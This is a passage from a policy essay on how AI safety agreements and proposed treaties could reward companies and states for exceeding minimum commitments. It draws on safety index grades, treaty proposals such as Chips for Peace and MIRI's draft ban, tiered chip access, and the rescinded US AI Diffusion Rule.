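Independent assessments find large differences between companies that signed the same commitments. One is the winter 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. Outside experts graded eight companies, using 35 indicators in six areas.

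| Company | Overall grade | Seoul commitments | EU Code, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | C+ | Signed | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | D | Signed | Safety chapter only |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | D | Signed | Not signed |
| Meta | D | Signed | Refused |
| DeepSeek | D | Not signed | Not signed |
| Alibaba | D− | Not signed | Not signed |

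Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments is a weak guide to its grade. The six signatories' grades range from C+ to D, and DeepSeek, which did not sign, did as well as three of them. However, Chinese companies had their own safety commitment, organised by an industry alliance.

The full EU Code separates the companies better, since its three signatories in the table have the three highest grades. But they are also the three that had safety frameworks before Seoul, so they had less to change in order to sign, like the countries that joined the Helsinki Protocol when their emissions were already falling. Their grades are therefore weak evidence that the Code improved the companies, especially since the index appeared only a few months after they signed.

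The grades involve considerable judgement, and an organisation that worries about catastrophe may weigh the evidence differently from a customer who wants a reliable chatbot. The grades also do not show that the leading companies were very safe, since no company scored above D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. An agreement could set a threshold that today's leaders comfortably exceed and still leave much of the danger.

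*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked more directly at how much companies differ above the Seoul minimum. It scored 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. All 12 had met the main Seoul commitment by publishing a framework, but their scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

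A company that adopted the best practice in each area from across the 12 frameworks would have scored 52%, so even the leader could have improved by copying companies with lower overall scores. An agreement that based its threshold on the best existing practice in each area, instead of on the best company, would require every company to improve. But the scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company could raise its score by writing a better document without changing how it builds AI.

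Neither assessment formally rewards a company for a better grade, and none of the company agreements in the table uses the scores to decide on access, approval or inspections. A high grade may still help with customers, employees or investors. That would resemble Xiao's design of one entry standard with detailed scores above it, except that the scores come from outsiders.

The strength of this reputation effect is uncertain. Between the summer and winter 2025 editions of the index, OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C, while Anthropic stayed at C+. These small changes could reflect real improvement, but the indicators also changed between editions.

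Countries receive even less for a good assessment. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information up to the end of August 2026 to examine how prepared 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. It placed each country in a tier on 22 indicators. The top two tiers, S and A, meant that the country had relatively stable arrangements.

| Area | Share of assessments in the top two tiers |
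|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability and the wider AI ecosystem | 27% |

Within these areas, 16 of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for setting standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and five for controlling how developers deploy AI systems. Fourteen did well on taking part in international mechanisms, but only seven did well on sharing risk information and holding joint exercises across borders.

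We would expect roughly this pattern if joining an agreement is easier than building the capacity to reduce risk. But the agreements may not have caused it, because a standards committee is cheaper than a team that can test frontier models. The 13 high-income countries were also better prepared overall than the other 11, which may reflect what they could afford more than how much they cared about safety.

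The assessment relies on public information, so it may underrate a government that tests in secret and overrate one with impressive rules that nobody enforces. The World Internet Conference says the results are not a ranking of countries. WAICO and the Council of Europe convention do not use the results, so a government that built a good incident-reporting system would get no extra membership benefit from its higher tier.

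## How would proposed AI treaties reward members that go further?

Unlike existing agreements, most proposed AI treaties would use chips or market access as rewards, but only to persuade states to join. Under four designs published between 2023 and 2025, a state would get no extra benefits for exceeding its obligations, although some of these designs would give companies or individual data centres a reason to do more.

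### Trade among certified states

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. To be certified, a state would have to adopt the agreed rules and show that it could enforce them. In their sketch, the state would license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, models trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, and the firms that train large models.

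The membership benefit is trade. Certified states would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with outsiders could lose its own certificate. Each new member would then close another market to outsiders and make membership more valuable. In the one-threshold model, doubling the benefit from 10 to 20 raises the furthest a state would climb to join from about 4.5 points to 6.3, so the organisation could demand more as it grew. But Trager and colleagues warn that a key state's departure could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement.

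The benefits stop growing at certification. The standard can rise, and the proposal predicts that it will change quickly. For example, the computing threshold could fall as better algorithms achieve more with the same computing power. The proposal also suggests that aligned states could enforce stricter standards among themselves while a global minimum applied to everyone else. This is the closest any of the four designs comes to an upper tier, but "aligned" describes a state's politics more than its safety record, and the main extra benefit the proposal mentions is that such states would share information more willingly.

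Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar rule for chips alone. Only states with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. Within each state, a company would have to accept oversight before accumulating enough chips to train a frontier model. Both rules are pass-fail, but Belfield also describes five levels of security for AI models, defined by the research organisation RAND, that could serve as tiers. In 2024 no company met the third level, which should probably be enough to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. A government could let a company accumulate more chips at each higher level.

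### Benefits according to need

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies, which contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep dangerous capabilities away from non-members. States could choose the help they wanted, such as subsidised use of AI models, computing power to run them, training or cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

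Under this scheme, too, members would gain nothing by exceeding the minimum safety requirements. Benefits would depend on need, and the states that gain most from AI would have to pay in. That may be fair, and poorer countries may not join otherwise. But the governments that oversee the most dangerous developers would mostly be donors, so promising more aid would not persuade them to exceed the minimum.

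Members would negotiate common standards and write them into their own laws. They could raise the standards, but an increase would take effect in each country only after its legislature acted. O'Keefe expects inspections by a central body, reviews by other members and pressure from powerful states to make lagging members comply.

### A ban, and a power to pause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superhuman AI, has drafted an agreement to stop anyone from building it. According to MIRI's *Summary*, members would ban all training above 10²⁴ computing operations and allow training between 10²² and 10²⁴ only with approval and monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes an estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit.

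The main benefit for the United States and China would be each side's assurance that the other had stopped too. Other states could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and might face sanctions if they stayed out. None of these incentives would increase if a member did more than the agreement required.

The limits would be fairly easy to change. A technical body could revise them unless the United States or China objected, and its head could make emergency changes lasting up to 30 days. More fundamental changes would need both countries' agreement, and members would hold a review every three years. Giving only two governments a veto can make decisions faster than giving one to two hundred, but either of the two could block a stricter limit indefinitely.

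*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would halt development only if it looked too dangerous. States would require audits of every model above a computing threshold, and of its developer's security and management. If government AI safety institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make sure the model's development paused. The institutes would also set and revise the threshold, so it could change without a new treaty.

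None of the treaty's listed provisions gives members a material benefit. Its proposers consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives, but do not include either in the terms. A state would therefore join mainly to reduce the risk, and would get no reward for stricter audits.

A company, by contrast, may be able to avoid a pause by improving its safeguards if its model is close to the point at which an institute would order one. A more capable model would presumably need stronger safeguards to pass, so a more ambitious company would have more reason to improve them. The treaty would in effect reward better safeguards with permission to build more dangerous models, which is acceptable only if the institutes can judge the safeguards accurately. The UK's institute said in 2024 that its tests could not yet certify a system as safe.

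### Doing more than a ban requires

A state cannot go further than a ban on nuclear tests requires, because complying already means carrying out none. A ban on large AI training runs leaves slightly more room to exceed the requirement, because a member could stop at 10²³ operations when the limit is 10²⁴. But if 10²⁴ is safe, the member gives up useful systems without any gain in safety, and if it isn't, the remedy is to lower the limit for everyone.

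Bunching is also less of a problem under a ban than under a minimum requirement. If Chips for Peace set a minimum level of security and every member did only that much, some could probably have done more to reduce the risk. The MIRI agreement would still be working as intended if every developer trained models just below its limit. The danger would come from developers who found ways to get more capability out of the permitted computing power, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient training.

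Members could still go further in two useful ways. They could make their compliance easier to verify, for instance by accepting inspections at shorter notice or paying for better monitoring equipment. This would give rivals less reason to suspect them and to restart their own programmes. They could also fund more safety research, since MIRI presents the agreement as a way to gain time for it.

The draft encourages members to contribute to verification but does not require or reward them for doing so. However, a facility must close if inspectors cannot confirm what its chips are doing, so a state has an incentive to develop better monitoring until all of its data centres pass inspection and can stay open.

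### What could an upper tier offer?

To reward verification, research or stricter safeguards, a sponsor would need benefits it could reserve for the best members. The table compares six such benefits by whether the sponsor can withhold them, divide them between tiers, and withdraw them later.

| Reward | Withhold? | Divide? | Withdraw? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, while few firms can make them | Yes | Future deliveries only | Increase capability |
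| Supervised computing | Yes | Yes, very finely | Yes, quickly | Increases capability, though the supplier can limit its use |
| Model access | Yes, if the owner keeps the model | Yes | Yes, unless the member has a copy | May help misuse |
| Safety research | Yes, but at others' risk | Partly | No | Refusal can leave weak members less safe |
| Votes | Yes | Yes, by weighting | Yes, but with a political fight | Powerful states may insist on them anyway |
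| Lighter inspection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Makes cheating easier |

Supervised computing seems to meet these tests best, because the supplier can adjust or stop it at any time. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) explains that the supplier can also give users direct control of the hardware, or offer only ready-made tools that leave them less freedom. An agreement could start members with the tools and give them more control at a higher tier.

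A supplier that can quickly withdraw a benefit can also break its promise to provide it. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around shared computing could end up more vulnerable if the supplier cuts off access. A cautious government might therefore spend little on reaching the upper tier. The agreement could reassure it by requiring several months' notice, or a ruling by an independent panel, before a supplier withdraws the benefit. But a member caught cheating would then keep its computing for longer.

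Supervised computing also would not be much of a reward for the United States or China, which have far more computing power than other countries. They would probably care more about votes, access to each other's markets, or each other's restraint.

Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. This might be necessary to get powerful states to join, but it rewards capability instead of safety. An agreement could add a few seats for the members with the best safety records. Those seats would give their holders little influence under the MIRI draft, where the United States and China can each veto decisions.

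Lighter inspection is an easy reward to provide, and a strong member may not need much checking against the entry standard. In the two-tier example, entry requires level 6 and the leader would choose 8 anyway. But the upper tier requires 9.5. Membership in that tier is worth an extra 1.8, and the leader saves about 1.1 a year if it secretly returns to 8, so it will stay at 9.5 only if the chance of an inspection is at least 63%. The sponsor can therefore check the leader's basic practices less often, but not the practices that earned it the upper tier. Under a ban, even this relaxation would be risky, since the members with the most chips are best able to hide a dangerous training run.

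### When the reward adds to the danger

An AI agreement that rewards members with chips may make their AI more hazardous, whereas an environmental programme can reward a clean factory with publicity or lower taxes without adding to its hazards. O'Keefe also worries that a state could take shared computing power and models, leave the agreement and use them without its restrictions.

The danger exists even if no one cheats. Suppose the leader is at its standalone level of 8, and the sponsor sets an upper tier at the highest level the leader will accept for a given reward. Suppose also that the reward is in chips, and that each unit of it adds enough capability to cancel half a point of safety.

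| Reward paid in chips | Points of safety gained | Points cancelled by capability | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 12.5 | 5 | 6.25 | −1.25 |

A small reward reduces the risk but a large one increases it, because each further point of safety is harder to achieve than the last, while each extra chip adds about the same danger. The best reward in this example is 2.

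Giving chips to a weaker member brings a worse return. Suppose the member with a standalone level of 2 has already moved up to 6 for an entry benefit worth 8, which just covers its costs. Another 2 in chips would persuade it to move up less than half a point further, but the chips would cancel a whole point. If chips must be used to reward doing more, they should go to members already comfortably above the minimum.

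The figures are invented, and the real effect depends on how a member uses the chips. For example, a hospital that runs an approved diagnostic model adds little danger. O'Keefe tentatively suggests that controls built into chips might one day block risky uses, and supervised computing offers some of the same protection now. Giving chips to a member that could easily buy them elsewhere would not make it more dangerous, but the member would also have little reason to earn them.

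Dennis and colleagues discuss sharing the profits or tax revenue from AI. This avoids part of the problem because a sponsor could divide the money exactly and pay it each year. A government could spend its share on chips, though export controls might prevent this.

Safety research raises the opposite difficulty. If an agreement reserves a better method of controlling AI for its top tier, developers elsewhere keep using worse ones. For a weakest-link risk, everyone may be safest if the research goes to the member that has done the least to earn it. Governments sometimes share safety information with rivals. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States gives other countries, including China, data on objects in orbit to help prevent satellite collisions.

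An agreement could give proven safety methods to everyone and reward members that go further with research funding or places in a joint laboratory. It might still have to withhold safety methods that also make models more capable. Trager and colleagues recognise a similar problem with safety standards, some of which may reveal how frontier developers build their systems.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

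Sharing capability may reduce risk if it persuades a rival to stop racing. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to seek them and in return receive help with civilian nuclear power. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) examines whether a similar bargain could work for AI.

In their model, two states build up knowledge through research, and one starts ahead. Research produces discoveries at random, but it can also cause accidents that harm both states. The first state to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough of great strategic value, gains a lasting advantage, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

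Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes on an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets steady benefits without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. If either breaks the bargain, both return to racing.

The bargain may work only if the leader has a moderate lead. In one numerical example, both states cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. With a lead of three or more, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears the laggard. When ordinary advances in AI are worth less, a laggard that is far behind gives up or accepts a deal, so a large lead prevents a race.

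Offering the laggard money to stop racing can fail where sharing knowledge works. If the leader pays all at once, the laggard can keep the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, it eventually gets so far ahead that it has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard, expecting this, refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

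Rewards that a sponsor can easily withdraw give it leverage over the member, but no reason to keep its own promise. A reward that the member keeps, such as knowledge, makes the sponsor's promise more believable but also makes it easier for the member to leave. Which kind of reward is better depends on which side is more likely to break the agreement.

Sharing technology can also make a race worse. Dennis and colleagues cite other modelling in which sharing narrows the gap and gives a laggard a reason to compete when it would otherwise have stayed out. Stafford and Trager avoid this by keeping the gap constant, but negotiators would find it hard to measure the gap or agree on what counts as one discovery.

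The bargain also rewards a laggard for stopping and gives the leader no reason to be more careful. Stafford and Trager do not model spending on safety, and they treat transformative AI as a prize for the state that builds it. If that state might lose control of the AI, as MIRI fears, guaranteeing the leader's victory does not remove the main danger. The bargain would work better as a supplement to a treaty that also restrained the leader.

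### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers of access to advanced AI chips. It was an export regulation, not an agreement that countries could join, but it is the closest a government has come to offering tiered chip access as a reward.

| Group | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|
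| The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan | Few limits |
| Most other countries | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes | Effectively barred |

A country in the middle group could roughly double its chip limit by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security. A firm that met detailed requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and reporting could buy up to about 320,000 chips over two years, more than three times a country's doubled limit. Approved firms based in the top group could place up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one country in the middle group.

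The rule therefore rewarded companies for better security, which none of the four treaty designs does. Countries were offered a smaller reward and had no fixed test they could pass to join the top group. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in that group, while Poland and Portugal were in the middle one. The requirements were also meant mainly to stop theft and smuggling, so a company that tested its models more thoroughly for dangerous abilities would not have earned more chips.

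The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Here the stigma of a lower tier harmed the rule's sponsor as well as the countries below the top tier. Chip makers had also objected to losing sales. Because the rule never fully operated, there is no evidence on whether its rewards would have improved security.

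By January 2026, the government had issued no general replacement and was instead using separate deals and licences, whose terms may have changed since. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it would build at home with American chips. That November, the Commerce Department allowed one company in the Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. A separate programme, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes exports of American chips, models and software as a package.

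Individual deals could in principle improve safety more than common tiers, as personal thresholds did in the four-member example, because the United States could ask each buyer for the strictest safety measures it would accept. But the United States has used its bargaining power to seek investment and market share as well as security, and a country outside the talks cannot tell how many more chips it would get by making a data centre safer.

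Even China, which was in the bottom group under the rescinded rule, gained a way to buy better chips. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began considering licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but not the company's best. The conditions covered supplies for American customers, independent testing of the chips, and the buyers' security procedures. The US government was also to receive 25% of the proceeds. None of the conditions required China to regulate its AI developers more strictly.
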